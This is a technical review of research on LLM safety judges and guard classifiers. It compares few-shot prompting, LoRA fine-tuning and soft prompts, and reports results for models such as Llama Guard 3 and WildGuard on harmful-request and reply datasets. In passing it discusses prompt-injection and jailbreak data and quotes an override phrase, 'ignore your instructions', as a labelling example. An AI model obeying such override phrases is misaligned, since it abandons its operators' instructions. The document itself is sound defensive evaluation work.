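An example can show a judge how to write its answer, which probably explains why the smallest model no longer scored zero on all three categories once it was given examples. A judge that named the same category every time would score 100% on that category, so the zeros mean that the model either called everything safe or wrote its categories in a form that the program couldn't read. With examples, it scored 100% on suicide and 0% on the other two, which is exactly what a judge would score by answering "suicide" every time. The paper counts this as perfect suicide detection, but it seems more likely that the model learned only the answer format.

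An example can also show where one category ends and another begins. Without examples, the three larger models got essentially every suicide description right but did badly on drugs, so they were probably labeling drug scenes as suicide, which is a reasonable reading of someone in despair next to a pile of pills. The few-shot prompt that the researchers printed includes a scene of this kind, with crushed pills on a table, and labels it as drugs. With examples, accuracy on drugs rose by 58 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 47 for the largest, while accuracy on suicide fell by about 5 points for each. The 3-billion-parameter model gained only 8 points on drugs, so a model may need to be a certain size to learn a distinction like this from an example.

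The weapons category was harder. The printed prompt has two scenes with guns. A person trembling with a gun in their lap is labelled as weapons, while a person reaching for a gun in desperation is labelled as suicide. It's hard to see what rule separates the two. In the single run on all six categories, the largest model's accuracy on weapons fell from 47% to 40% with examples, and the 8-billion-parameter model's rose only from 14% to 19%.

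Finally, the examples affect how often the judge answers "unsafe". The printed prompt has six examples, one for each category, and all of them are unsafe. Six "unsafe" verdicts in a row make the same verdict more probable for the seventh description. Pinzuti and colleagues report accuracy on the two-step task only for unsafe descriptions and give no false-alarm rate, so a judge that flagged everything would not have scored any worse.

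### Training the smallest model

Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the smallest model's mean accuracy to 86%, from 33% when it was given examples instead. This is slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter model scored with examples. The fine-tuned model needs less than 2 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the largest needs more than 20 times as much. This is the study's most useful result for a mental health app that should keep users' words on their own device. However, the fine-tuned model was much less accurate than the largest model on the suicide category (81% versus 95.5%), and the app's developer might care more about that category than about average accuracy.

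DistilBERT is much smaller than even the smallest Llama model, yet after three passes through the training data it scored only 2 points lower. So the 86% is due mostly to the thousands of labelled descriptions rather than to the underlying language model.

Pinzuti and colleagues trained only a 1-billion-parameter model, so their study can't show at what size training stops helping, although they write of a threshold at 1 billion. A trained 8-billion-parameter model might have done better still. Elesedy and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on BeaverTails, and training helped at all three sizes.

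### One example on its own

Studies of safety judges rarely measure one-shot use by itself. Most compare no examples with several, or with one per category, as in the prompt above.

In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models on 982 social media posts and machine-written texts, with every number of examples from zero to six. For each item, a program found the most similar texts in the training data and put them in the prompt as examples.

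On toxicity, a single example did not improve any of the four models. GPT-4o needed at least three examples to beat its zero-shot result, and the other models never beat theirs. Examples helped every model identify which of 24 social groups a text is about (one option is "no target"), and a single example raised the smaller Llama model's score from 0.48 to 0.64. One example also helped both Llama models mark the words that make a text toxic.

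This fits the Llama results above. Those models already recognized toxicity reasonably well, with zero-shot F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.78, close to the 0.79 of RoBERTa, a small classifier that Atil and colleagues had trained on the task. A list of 24 groups, by contrast, is an arbitrary convention, and an example shows the model part of it.

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) tested prompts containing one example for each label, using examples on which the human evaluators had agreed. The tests included a medical-safety dataset and found no significant gain in agreement between models and people. The paper suggests that the longer prompts may have made the instructions harder to follow.

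A single example can reasonably be expected to mislead a judge. The cooking judge from earlier, for instance, is given only advice to lift a hot pan with a wet cloth, labelled "unsafe".

- The label is the only verdict in the prompt, so it makes "unsafe" more probable for whatever comes next. Models can be very sensitive to such cues: in *Safety-Flag* (2026), swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut Llama 3.1 8B's false-alarm rate on the XSTest benchmark from 97% to 33%.
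- The category is burns. The example doesn't help with knives or gas leaks, and it may lead the model to flag advice about a dry cloth, which is fine.
- The position is as influential as it can be, because the example is always the last labelled text before the item. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, found a recency bias in multimodal models, which did better when the most relevant example came last. If the last example is irrelevant, the same bias presumably does harm.

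Adding a safe example would balance the labels, but then the operator has to decide which one comes last.

Recency alone doesn't explain the smallest Llama model's answers. The last of the six examples in its prompt was about drugs, yet the model scored 0% on drugs. The answer it gave most often was suicide, which was fourth in the list.

### Which examples, how many and in what order

In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) drew five examples at random, repeated the draw five times and looked at how much the results varied. They drew at random because a safety team often can't choose examples by hand and keep the ones that work, as people who write few-shot prompts normally do. When a new slur or kind of attack appears, the team has only the few cases users happened to report.

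Their judge was PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on four of five safety rules, then tested it on the fifth, with and without five examples of that rule in the prompt. On a dataset of moral judgements, the examples raised F1 by 0.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the rule, and each gain was smaller than its standard error. On toxic comments, the examples clearly raised AUC for the general "toxic" rule, from 0.72 to 0.78, but changed it by no more than 0.03 for threats, insults, obscenity and identity hate. They conclude that no method improved on the starting model with only five examples, which slightly understates the toxicity results.

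Later work on toxicity and hate speech has mostly been just as discouraging about adding examples. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found no few-shot prompt for hate speech that matched its zero-shot prompt on a model with 4 billion parameters, while training the same model clearly helped. The paper cleaned up the zero-shot outputs so that "yes" and "Yes." both counted, which removed one of the usual advantages of examples. In *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), which studies messages between software developers, examples left GPT-4.1's recall on toxic messages at 20% and lowered DeepSeek's to 42%. So examples don't always push a judge towards "unsafe".

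*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on the choice of examples. Models moderated posts from the social network Bluesky, many of them with images. The prompt contained about 100 examples: ten posts that Bluesky's own system had flagged for each of nine kinds of violation, and ten safe posts. The researchers chose the flagged posts in three ways and measured the false-alarm rate on 1,000 random posts, pooled over ten models.

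| How the researchers chose the flagged posts | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| The most typical posts for each violation | 13.6% |
| Random posts for each violation | 17.2% |
| The posts most similar to the item | 28.7% |

Choosing the most similar posts as examples doubled the false alarms. For "rude", they rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with similar ones. If the post to be judged is a harmless but grumpy one about a football match, the program searches only the posts that Bluesky flagged and gives the judge ten grumpy posts about sport labelled "rude". It includes none of the many similar posts that Bluesky left alone.

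Atil and colleagues also used the most similar texts, having found in early tests that this worked well. The difference may be that they searched a training set in which slightly more than half of the texts were not toxic, so a harmless item could retrieve harmless neighbours. If so, choosing examples by similarity is reliable only when the collection has safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones.

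Even the best choice of examples did no better than a written policy. With typical examples, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59 on the random posts, compared with 0.60 with Bluesky's full policy and no examples. Only about 27 of those posts were harmful, so the two scores are effectively equal. For Gemma 4, an open model, examples raised recall from 67% to 92% but lowered precision from 42% to 31%, as one would expect from a prompt full of violations. Majumdar and colleagues also found that examples made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and made GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much, largely because of the images in the examples.

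There is no reliable rule for how many examples to use. Some papers report that performance levels off after a certain number, but *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) found that on general tasks these plateaus don't consistently hold when the selection and order of examples vary. *OptiSeq* (2025) shows that reordering the same examples can by itself change a model's output, and that the best order depends on both the model and the examples. Pinzuti and colleagues printed one of the 720 possible orders of their six examples.

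### Soft prompts: training the prompt instead of the model

There is a method between few-shot use and fine-tuning. A model converts each token of its prompt into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, before it does anything else. In prompt tuning, developers put a few extra vectors in front of the others and train those. The extra vectors are called a soft prompt, and they need not correspond to any words. If $P$ is the soft prompt, $E(x)$ stands for the vectors of the ordinary prompt and item, and $y$ is the correct label, then training looks for

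$$\min_{P} \; -\log p(y \mid P, E(x))$$

averaged over the labelled examples. This is the same loss as in fine-tuning, but the model's weights stay fixed. The examples affect the judge through $P$, so the operator doesn't have to send them with every item.

Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, used soft prompts of ten vectors on PaLM. These had 81,920 trainable parameters, compared with the model's 62 billion weights. On five datasets of offensive dialogue, they compared a soft prompt trained on 80 examples with the better of a 6-shot and a 12-shot prompt. The scores are F1, averaged over three random draws of examples.

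| Dataset | Best few-shot prompt | Soft prompt, 80 examples | Soft prompt, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParlAI, ordinary messages | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ParlAI, messages written to fool a classifier | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| ParlAI, whole conversations | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Chats with a bot, last two turns | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Chats with a bot, last four turns | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

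The soft prompt with 80 examples did best on four of the five datasets. On a separate set of news comments, it did best on five of seven labels, all except "dismissive" and "unhealthy". It also did at least about as well as BERT, an older and much smaller model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on 24,000 examples for each ParlAI dataset. Mozes and colleagues concluded that a small forum could label enough data in a day to build a judge for its own rules.

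The soft prompt and the few-shot prompts aren't compared on equal terms, because the soft prompt had about 7 to 13 times as many labels. PaLM's context window was too short for 80 examples, so nobody could check whether the extra labels or the training made the difference. Newer models don't have that limit. The Bluesky prompts contained about 100 examples, more than the soft prompts had, and only matched a written policy. But Majumdar and colleagues didn't train a soft prompt on the same examples, so the question remains open.

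The result also depends heavily on the model. A soft prompt trained on 80 examples gave T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, an F1 of only 0.18 on the messages written to fool a classifier. With 2,000 examples, its F1 reached 0.91, the same as PaLM's.

Five examples are too few even for PaLM. Balashankar and colleagues trained soft prompts on five examples of their "harm" rule and got an F1 of 31.6 when they chose the examples at random, but only 9.0 when they deliberately picked the five that looked most like the older rules. When they added 100 similar examples from the older rules to the training data, F1 rose to 38.4 with the random choices and 32.7 with the deliberate ones, so the result depended much less on which five examples they chose.

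## Five guard models before and after training on new labels

The soft prompts above were trained on at most 2,000 examples, without changing the model's weights. In October 2026 Mishra and colleagues, at the Indian Institute of Technology Guwahati, trained the weights of five released models on nearly 30,000 labelled pairs of request and reply. All five scored higher afterwards, Llama Guard 3 by a very large margin and WildGuard only slightly. It is harder to tell how much their judgement improved, because the models had already learned other definitions of harm and a single prompted model wrote the labels for both training and testing.

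### The pairs and their labels

The 6,000 requests came from four public datasets. AdvBench supplied 520 plainly harmful instructions, and Chatbot Arena supplied ordinary user messages. The other two, deepset and xTRam1, mix harmless requests with prompt injections, which make up about five in six of the requests labelled malicious. Seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters answered every request, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. Dropping 56 request-reply pairs without a clear verdict left 41,944, of which Gemini had labelled 1,535 (3.66%) as harmful.

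The label for a request and reply pair depends heavily on the reply. Of the 509 requests that got a harmful reply from at least one model, only 18 got one from all seven. The datasets' own labels for the requests matched Gemini's labels for the pairs only 50% of the time.

Two annotators checked 1,050 pairs. The first agreed with Gemini on 95.4% of them and the second on 92.6%, but most of that agreement was on safe pairs. Gemini labelled 163 of the pairs as harmful, and the counts imply that the first annotator confirmed 138 of these and the second only 94.

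The sample also can't be a random draw from the corpus, because Gemini labeled 15.5% of the sample harmful. Even a sample made up entirely of malicious requests would have had about 7% at most. Mishra and colleagues don't explain the difference, which affects any estimate of how many harmful pairs Gemini missed in the corpus. The first annotator marked 23 of the 887 pairs Gemini labeled safe as harmful, and the second marked 9. If those rates held across the corpus, Gemini would have missed about 1,050 harmful pairs by the first annotator's standard and about 410 by the second's.

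### Training when 96% of the pairs are safe

Only about 1,090 of the 29,710 training pairs were harmful, so a model could reach a low average loss by answering "safe" almost every time. Mishra and colleagues tried six ways of training each model:

- Standard training counts every pair equally.
- A weighted loss multiplies the loss on harmful pairs, so that missing one costs more.
- Oversampling repeats harmful pairs until they make up 20% of the data. Each one then appears between six and seven times.
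- Undersampling reaches the same 20% by discarding safe pairs, about 85% of them.
- Weighted oversampling, as the name suggests, combines repetition with weights.
- Focal loss shrinks the loss on pairs that the model already gets right.

If $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct label, focal loss replaces $-\log p$ with

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

With the common choice of $\gamma = 2$, a pair keeps 1% of its usual loss when the model assigns 90% probability to the correct label, and 81% when it assigns only 10%. The thousands of obviously safe pairs therefore have little influence on the model's weights.

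For each model, the researchers kept the method with the highest recall on 5,236 validation pairs held back from training. When recalls were within 0.02 of each other, they chose the method with the higher F1. They selected the weighted loss for Llama Guard 3, oversampling for WildGuard and Prompt Guard 2, and focal loss for LAYA. For the fifth model, a DeBERTa detector, they selected standard training, even though they say it doesn't work well on such unbalanced data.

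They then chose the threshold that gave each trained model its best F1 on the validation pairs and used it for the test. They don't say what threshold they used for the models as released. If they used a default, some of the rise in F1 comes from a better threshold rather than from training, so AUPRC is the safer measure of training's effect.

### Results on the test pairs

The test set has 6,998 request-reply pairs from 1,000 requests that the models had not trained on, and about 249 of the pairs are harmful. The table shows each model's results when it reads both the request and the reply, first as released and then after training. The counts in the last two columns follow from the published precision and recall.

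| Model | AUPRC | F1 | Harmful pairs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.252 → 0.885 | 0.250 → 0.807 | 111 → 218 | 527 → 73 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 0.615 → 0.685 | 0.596 → 0.655 | 183 → 189 | 182 → 139 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 0.357 → 0.646 | 0.445 → 0.675 | 106 → 187 | 121 → 118 |
| DeBERTa detector | 0.076 → 0.683 | 0.145 → 0.695 | 153 → 188 | 1,710 → 104 |
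| LAYA | 0.099 → 0.706 | 0.110 → 0.654 | 134 → 178 | 2,060 → 117 |

As released, Llama Guard 3 caught 111 of the 249 harmful pairs, a recall of 44.6%. Its precision was 17.4%, which means it flagged about 638 pairs in total and nearly five in six flags were false alarms. After training, it caught 218 of the harmful pairs and flagged only 291 pairs in total, so about three in four flags were correct.

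After training, WildGuard caught 6 more harmful pairs and raised 43 fewer false alarms. These gains may be little more than noise, because WildGuard's AUPRC rose by only 0.07, while the 95% confidence interval for the trained Llama Guard 3 is 0.09 wide (0.84 to 0.93). The intervals may also be too narrow if they treat pairs as independent. The corpus has about three harmful replies for every request that received any, and at that rate the 249 harmful test pairs come from only about 80 requests.

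The other four trained models have overlapping intervals, and Mishra and colleagues sensibly do not rank them. Prompt Guard 2 scored close to WildGuard with about an eightieth of the parameters. Llama Guard 3 scored clearly higher than both, but the reason is unclear. It and WildGuard were trained with different methods, and a method chosen for its recall may not give the highest AUPRC, so WildGuard might have reached a higher AUPRC with one of the other five methods.

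### What the scores before training measure

The "zero-shot" scores are those of the models as released, and Llama Guard 3's results show how much their earlier training matters. It had a recall of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 4% on Meta's own test of English replies, but 45% and 7.8% on the Guwahati pairs. Its F1 was 0.25 on these pairs, compared with the 0.939 that Meta reports. Part of this fall is due to the rarity of harmful pairs, since even with the recall and false-alarm rate from Meta's test, its F1 here would have been about 0.62. The rest is because its judgments agreed less with the labels on these pairs.

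Some of those disagreements are probably about policy. Llama Guard 3's 14 categories include defamation, false information about voting, and specialised medical, legal or financial advice. A detailed answer to an innocent medical question could therefore be unsafe under Meta's policy, while the question that Gemini answered was about malicious intent. The mismatch can also go the other way. Suppose a user writes "ignore your instructions and write a poem", and the assistant writes a harmless poem. The reply violates none of the 14 categories, but it arguably complies with a malicious intent. (Mishra and colleagues' own definition is unsettled here. In one place they define harm as compliance with a malicious intent, and in another as compliance plus harmful text, which would make the poem safe.)

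Many of the harmful pairs in the corpus are probably replies to injections or jailbreaks, given Prompt Guard 2's results. Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, says the model flags explicit attempts to override an assistant's instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. It was built for requests and was not trained to judge replies, yet as released it had a higher AUPRC than Llama Guard 3, which is about 90 times its size.

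The DeBERTa detector, from the security company Protect AI, also looks for prompt injection, but it flagged more than a quarter of the test pairs. The model card for its successor, *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, lists the original version's accuracy at detecting prompt injection as 94.8% on prompts from datasets outside its training data. On the Guwahati labels, however, its AUPRC was 0.076, when a random ranking would score about 0.036. LAYA, which is not a guard model, appears to be the general-purpose model Laya that Khan and Misri (2026) describe in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. Laya picks among named options for jobs such as sending a customer's message to the right department.

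A judge that identified malicious requests perfectly would still have a precision of at most about 6% here. Of the 1,000 test requests, 578 are labelled malicious, so the judge would flag about 4,050 pairs, of which at most 249 are harmful. When the researchers withheld the replies, WildGuard as released had a precision of 6.0% and Llama Guard 3 had 5.2%. Those scores reflect the difference between whether a request is malicious and whether the assistant complied far more than they reflect either model's skill.

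WildGuard scored highest before training on the new labels when the replies were included, probably because its earlier training was closest to the new task. According to *WildGuard*, its training data had nearly 38,000 pairs of request and reply, and often included both a refusal and a compliant reply to the same request. It was also trained to label refusals separately. It therefore had less to gain from the new labels, so its small improvement isn't evidence that training works badly on it.

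The choice of test set can change an untuned model's score just as much on public benchmarks. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 on five tests of replies, ranging from 0.45 on SafeRLHF to 0.90 on XSTest. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabeled items from WildGuard's dataset under a different rubric, and many labels changed. It attributes many of these changes to differences between the definitions rather than annotators' mistakes. One difficult case is a reply that refuses and then helps anyway.

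### Whether the models received the new definition

In its documentation, Meta invites developers to replace the category descriptions in Llama Guard 3's judge prompt with their own. Mishra and colleagues could therefore have put their definition of harm there, but they don't say whether they did. They call the models "off the shelf" and attribute the low scores to the models' training on other definitions, which suggests that they kept Meta's categories for Llama Guard 3.

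If so, the experiment has no baseline for Llama Guard 3 prompted with the right policy, so it is unclear how much of the increase from 0.252 to 0.885 required training. Running the old weights with the new definition in the prompt would have helped. The new prompt might not have closed much of the gap, since the original Llama Guard gained only 0.010 from OpenAI's categories and guard models vary in how well they follow a policy given only in the prompt.

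The same run isn't possible for Prompt Guard 2 or the DeBERTa detector, because neither takes written instructions. Training is the only way to give such models a new definition, so a low score before training is close to inevitable. LAYA reads a question and a list of options, so the researchers must have given it some question about the pairs, but they don't print it.

### What the training taught

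The models learned more than a definition from the training labels. When Mishra and colleagues tested the trained models without the assistants' replies, all except Llama Guard 3 still reached an AUPRC between 0.38 and 0.51, although the input didn't show whether the assistant had complied. They had presumably learned which kinds of request tend to draw harmful replies from these seven assistants. That helps on a test set with the same four sources and seven assistants, but it could cause errors when judging another assistant. Trained classifiers also often lose accuracy on data from other sources.

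Llama Guard 3 depended almost entirely on the reply, scoring only 0.052 without it. With only the first 30% of each reply, its AUPRC was already about 0.78. This may be because it had mostly learned to recognise an assistant starting to comply, which is often clear from the opening words.

Gemini labelled the training, validation and test pairs, so the models also learned to match its labels. The table below compares Llama Guard 3 with the two human annotators, using Gemini's labels as the ground truth. The annotators' figures come from the 1,050 audited pairs, and Llama Guard 3's come from the test set.

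| Labeller | Share of Gemini's harmful pairs marked harmful | Share of Gemini's safe pairs marked harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 85% | 2.6% |
| Second annotator | 58% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 as released | 45% | 7.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 after training | 88% | 1.1% |

After training, Llama Guard 3 agreed with Gemini at least as well as either person did, though the comparison is rough because the audited pairs may have been harder than the test pairs. A model that matches Gemini this closely has probably learned some of Gemini's peculiarities along with the definition. Where Gemini is consistently wrong, the test marks a model right for copying the error and wrong for judging the pair correctly.

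Models tend to share errors even without training on a judge's labels, and such training adds to the overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, and a stronger one among the most accurate judges they tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too.

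Consistent errors in training labels also do more harm than random ones. Khan and Misri replaced 20% of Laya's training labels with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when they picked the wrong labels at random, and by 7.4 points when they always used the option the model tends to confuse with the right one (one run each). They could measure the drop because they left the test labels unchanged. In the Guwahati study, any consistent errors by Gemini are also in the test labels, so a drop like this would not show up in the test scores.

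Llama Guard 3's gain is too large to come entirely from copying Gemini's errors. The first annotator confirmed 85% of Gemini's harmful labels, so at least one careful person would probably accept most of what the model learned. WildGuard's gain of 0.07, however, is small enough that it could come entirely from matching Gemini more closely.

Human labels on the test pairs would settle much of this. WildGuard's developers used GPT-4 to label and filter some of their training data, but had three people label each item in their main test set. Labelling a random sample can be enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a method that uses such a sample to estimate a judge's errors and correct the final comparison. In its constructed example, a judge's bias towards long answers hid a real improvement, and the correction recovered it. The existing audit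 is too small for this. If its 1,050 pairs were spread evenly across the corpus, about 175 are in the test set, and Gemini labelled only about 27 of those as harmful.

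## A prompted 8-billion-parameter model against small trained classifiers

The Guwahati study tested its trained judges only on requests from the same four sources as the training data, so it couldn't show how they would do on requests from other sources. Alderete and colleagues tested this in an October 2026 preprint. They trained classifiers with 400 million parameters on human-labelled requests and compared them with Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a general-purpose model about twenty times larger that received only a prompt. The trained classifiers did better on new requests from the same source, but much worse on two of the three other sources.

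All six researchers work at Fiddler AI, and two are also affiliated with universities (Simon Fraser and Georgia Tech). Fiddler sells small specialised models for checking safety, and its product passes unfamiliar cases to a large general-purpose model. The finding makes small classifiers look worse on their own, but it favours a product that combines them with a large model. The researchers wrote down most of their planned analyses before the runs began and labelled the later ones as such, which left less room to pick a convenient result.

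### Three untuned baselines

The task was to label a request as safe or unsafe before any reply existed. The requests came from Aegis 2.0, a public dataset with human labels. The researchers found that 219 of its 1,964 test requests also appeared in the training data, 34 of them with a different label. After they removed these and some redacted items, 29,095 requests remained for training and 1,709 for testing.

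The researchers trained two Ettin models, an encoder and a decoder that another team had pretrained on the same text. The encoder processes each word using the words on both sides of it, while the decoder uses only the words that come before, as chatbots do. The encoder gave its judgments through a classification head. The decoder used either a classification head, a one-word verdict, or a verdict followed by a reason. The researchers trained each of these four setups with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which made eight kinds of judge. They trained the kinds that give reasons nine times each and the others 15 times each, from different random starting points, and averaged the results.

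The simplest baseline gives every request the same answer. Its balanced accuracy is always 50%, which is the score a judge can get without looking at the requests.

Testing a small model before training shows how much the training added. Alderete and colleagues added "The request above is" after each request and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "safe" or "unsafe". This always yields a verdict, so it avoids the malformed output that left Llama2-7b with a score of zero. Before training, the encoder scored 51.5% and the decoder 48.0%, and training raised their scores by 30 to 35 points.

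The untrained models may still have had relevant information despite scoring near 50%. On another test set, the untrained encoder flagged 1.5% of the harmless requests and 1.2% of the harmful ones, so it labelled almost every request "safe". A judge with such a strong bias scores about 50% even if its probabilities rank the requests well. ROC-AUC would measure that ranking, but the paper reports it only for Ministral and the trained models with a head. Ettin also wasn't trained to follow instructions, so its untrained score is a weak test of prompting.

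The larger prompted model is a baseline for deciding whether a small judge is worth training when a capable model is already available. Ministral scored 76.8% when it wrote a one-word verdict and 77.1% when it added a reason. It scored 78.9% when the researchers compared its probabilities for the two labels, using the same one-word prompt. About 2.6% of the written verdicts named neither label and counted as wrong, which probably explains part of the 2-point difference.

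This baseline can't isolate the effect of training, because Ministral also differs from Ettin in size and model family. Training Ministral on the same 29,095 requests or prompting a small model that can follow instructions would have helped, but the study includes neither.

### The order reverses on other sources

The researchers ran every judge on three more test sets. WildJailbreak has harmful and harmless requests written by machine. About 62% of the 15,000 they used are in the style of a jailbreak. ToxicChat has real users' messages. OR-Bench has requests that look alarming but are harmless, such as one for a film scene in which a scientist conducts hypothetical experiments ethically. It also has 655 harmful requests, which serve as a check on judges that never flag anything.

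The table gives balanced accuracy on the first three test sets and the share of requests flagged on OR-Bench, all in percent. It includes five of the eight kinds of trained judge.

| Judge | Aegis 2.0 (in domain) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, harmless | OR-Bench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, untrained | 51.5 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Decoder, untrained | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.4 | 28.8 | 25.2 |
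| Ministral 8B, written verdict | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |
| Ministral 8B, word probabilities | 78.9 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 2.6 | 94.7 |
| Decoder with head, LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 | 78.4 |
| Decoder with verdict, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
| Decoder with verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
| Encoder with head, LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 | 89.0 |
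| Encoder with head, full fine-tuning | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 92.7 |

The trained judges scored between 78.0% and 84.6% in domain. All of them beat Ministral's written verdicts, but the two weakest fell just short of its score from word probabilities. Of the four trained judges with a head, the researchers consider only the fully fine-tuned encoder's lead firm (7.8 points, 95% interval 3.5 to 12.1). Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from Ministral's sensitivity to prompt wording rather than from differences between training runs.

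On WildJailbreak, the trained judges scored between 54.5% and 69.6%, while Ministral scored between 73.2% and 77.9% depending on the output format. The weakest trained judge was barely better than always giving the same answer. On OR-Bench, the trained judges flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless requests, compared with 2.0% to 2.6% for Ministral, which also caught at least as many of the harmful ones. On ToxicChat, the two groups' scores overlap, and a trained decoder that writes reasons had the best score, 86.3%.

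This is hard to predict from the in-domain scores. The LoRA-trained decoder that writes only a verdict was about as good as Ministral on Aegis 2.0 but flagged 25 times as many harmless requests on OR-Bench.

### Why a new threshold would not close the gap

A higher threshold would fix the false alarms if the trained judges still ranked harmful requests well above harmless ones. The researchers checked the ranking by computing ROC-AUC from the scores output by the trained judges with a head and from Ministral's word probabilities.

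| Test set | Ministral 8B | Worst trained judge with a head | Best trained judge with a head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 (in domain) | 0.862 | 0.871 | 0.927 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.903 | 0.560 | 0.773 |
| ToxicChat | 0.951 | 0.835 | 0.925 |
| OR-Bench | 0.994 | 0.653 | 0.918 |

On OR-Bench, the worst trained judge scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one only 65% of the time, compared with more than 99% for Ministral. On ToxicChat, the trained judges' balanced accuracy looked competitive, but there too they score harmful requests above harmless ones less often than Ministral does.

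A judge with a lower ROC-AUC can still do better at some thresholds, because ROC-AUC averages over all of them. So Alderete and colleagues also set each trained judge's threshold to match the recall of Ministral's written verdicts. The trained judges then flagged 30% to 87% of the harmless requests on OR-Bench, compared with Ministral's 2.65%, and 20% to 50% on WildJailbreak, compared with 4.85%. On ToxicChat, the best encoder had a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, compared with 6.9% for Ministral, if Ministral's unreadable answers count as errors. Without those answers, the encoder's rate was 6.4% and Ministral's was 3.9%.

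On one further test set, by contrast, the trained judges ranked the prompts as well as Ministral did or slightly better. This set consists of prompts from online forums, and its labels record whether a prompt is a jailbreak template, regardless of its content. The researchers suggest that the trained judges' deficit may be specific to labels about harmful content. This is weak evidence, though, since about a third of the forum prompts are also in the Aegis 2.0 training data.

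### Possible reasons for the reversal

The small classifiers may rely heavily on surface features that happen to correlate with the labels in Aegis 2.0. When the researchers put the in-domain test requests in capitals, which doesn't change what a request means, balanced accuracy fell by 8 to 23 points. They didn't try this on Ministral. The training data may also have contributed to false alarms, because one of its files repeats 3,363 unsafe requests, which raises the unsafe share from 51% to 59%. That could move the threshold, but it's less likely to explain such a poor ranking.

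The test sets could also favour Ministral, because they are public and its training data may have included text from them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guard models on public benchmark prompts and on 145 new ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts, by 6 to 57 points, and the model with the best overall accuracy dropped the most. Harder prompts may explain some of the drop, but scores on public test sets still warrant some caution.

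Language models wrote and filtered the OR-Bench requests, so a request counts as harmless partly because other language models judged it harmless. This gives a prompted language model an advantage. WildJailbreak is also synthetic. ToxicChat is the only one of the three with real users' messages and the only one with a mixed result. People labelled a little over half of those messages. I doubt that the origin of the labels explains a 66% false-alarm rate on requests like the one about the film scene, but it could make the gap look wider than it would be on real traffic.

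### Training on a reason after the verdict

The decoders that wrote a reason after the verdict did better than those that wrote only a verdict. Ministral wrote the reasons for the training data, using one sentence to justify the human label for each request. With LoRA, learning to write these sentences raised the decoder's in-domain score from 78.7% to 82.7% and its WildJailbreak score from 55.7% to 69.0%. It also cut false alarms on OR-Bench from 66% to 29%. With full fine-tuning, the in-domain gain was only 1.3 points, which could be noise.

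To find out what made the difference in training, the researchers replaced the reasons in three ways and retrained the LoRA decoder.

| What followed the verdict in training | In-domain score | False alarms on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| A reason for some other request | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| A reason for another request with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
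| The reason for this request | 82.7% | 29.1% |

Extra length alone didn't help in domain, as the fixed sentence shows. A reason that belonged to another request kept about half of the gain, which is odd, and the researchers don't have a full explanation. The rest of the gain depended on the reason fitting the request. (Some guard models reason before the verdict instead, which is a different technique because the reasoning can then change the answer.)

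### Equal effort on both sides

Part of the gain from reasons may come from a poor choice of learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Halving the rate for the LoRA decoder that writes only a verdict raised its score by 1.7 points, which reduces the gain from reasons from 4.0 points to 2.3. The researchers didn't retrain the decoder with reasons at the lower rate, which might have raised its score too.

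The comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning shows the same problem more clearly. At the conventional learning rates, the fully fine-tuned encoder beat the LoRA encoder by 2.1 points. The researchers then tried six rates for each method on separate validation data and repeated the test with the best rate for each. LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, so the earlier gap came from a conventional rate that happened to suit full fine-tuning better.

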